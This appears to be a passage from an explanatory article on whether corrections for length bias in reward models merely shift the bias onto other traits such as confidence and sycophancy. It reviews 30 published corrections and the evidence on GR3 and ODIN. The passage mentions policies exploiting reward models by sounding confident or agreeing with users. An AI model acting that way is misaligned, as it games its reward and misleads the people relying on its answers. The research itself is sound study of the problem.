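| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Useful content removed |

The reward model, the correction and the benchmark are the same in all four rows, and so is every benchmark result.

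The proof requires that the benchmark responses come from a source other than the starting policy, as they usually do. If they came from that policy, a tester who knew $\beta$ could reweight them to estimate the result of training. That estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the policy to write responses it rarely wrote before.

Testing the trained policy's own responses measures the two changes directly. The developer trains one policy with the correction and one without, or has each version of the reward model choose among many samples, and compares the quality of the results. The developer also measures traits the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They also recommend testing at least two starting policies from different model families, because the outcome depends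 on the policy.

They also ask developers to report how the correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same, so a benchmark that counts only correct rankings would not detect the change. But at a fixed $\beta$, halving the scores has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without moving it to another trait. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others showed better quality in the trained or selected responses but did not measure a wide enough range of other traits to show whether the bias had moved. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of trained or selected responses.

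The evidence for the five failures varies in strength. One is Park and colleagues' (2024) version of DPO with a length penalty. At one setting, its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%, in single training runs. Two others balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the training data. The last two are *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and Fein and colleagues' method. The evidence against them comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own test with 64 responses, where most differences were small.

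The other 25 works are unproven rather than failed. Nobody can fully meet the standard, because a developer can only measure traits that someone has thought of. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and say that such tests can rule out substitution only among the traits measured.

### How the corrections measure up

GR3 is not among the 30 works, but it meets part of the standard. Li and colleagues tested trained policies on their own responses and compared them with ordinary GRPO. For chat, however, they report only judge scores and length, and they did not measure confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy. Both chat models also come from the Qwen3 family. A judge that favors confident answers could give higher scores for the change that Lamparth and colleagues warn about.

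GR3 may do less harm than the correction at $\lambda = 8$, because its policies returned to roughly their original length, whereas the clear damage at $\lambda = 8$ came with responses 11% shorter than the starting model's. At $\lambda = 4$, where length was close to its starting value, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. But GR3 removed about half the length that ordinary GRPO produced for the larger model, while $\lambda = 8$ removed only a sixth, so GR3 could do more harm if the harm depends on how strongly the correction opposes the reward model. Asking both Qwen3 policies the TriviaQA questions and having them state their confidence would help to settle this.

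ODIN's tests also included two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its policy scored 34.6% with responses averaging 230 tokens, compared with 33.9% for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and 32.7% before training. MMLU scores did not change. However, multiple-choice tests can miss a decline in written answers, as happened with MMLU and Lamparth and colleagues' penalised policy. The human ratings at matched length are better evidence, but students who judge open-ended responses may not notice factual errors. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports only an average of its trained policies' results on eight benchmarks, which could hide a loss on one of them.

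The objection matters least for tasks with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, GR3 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its average response from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Ordinary GRPO reached 57.1% with an average of 11,079 tokens. The reward in this experiment is correctness, so the policy can't gain by sounding confident. Zheng and colleagues used learned reward models, but they also measured whether the chosen solutions were correct, so any new bias that led to worse choices would have lowered their reported accuracy.
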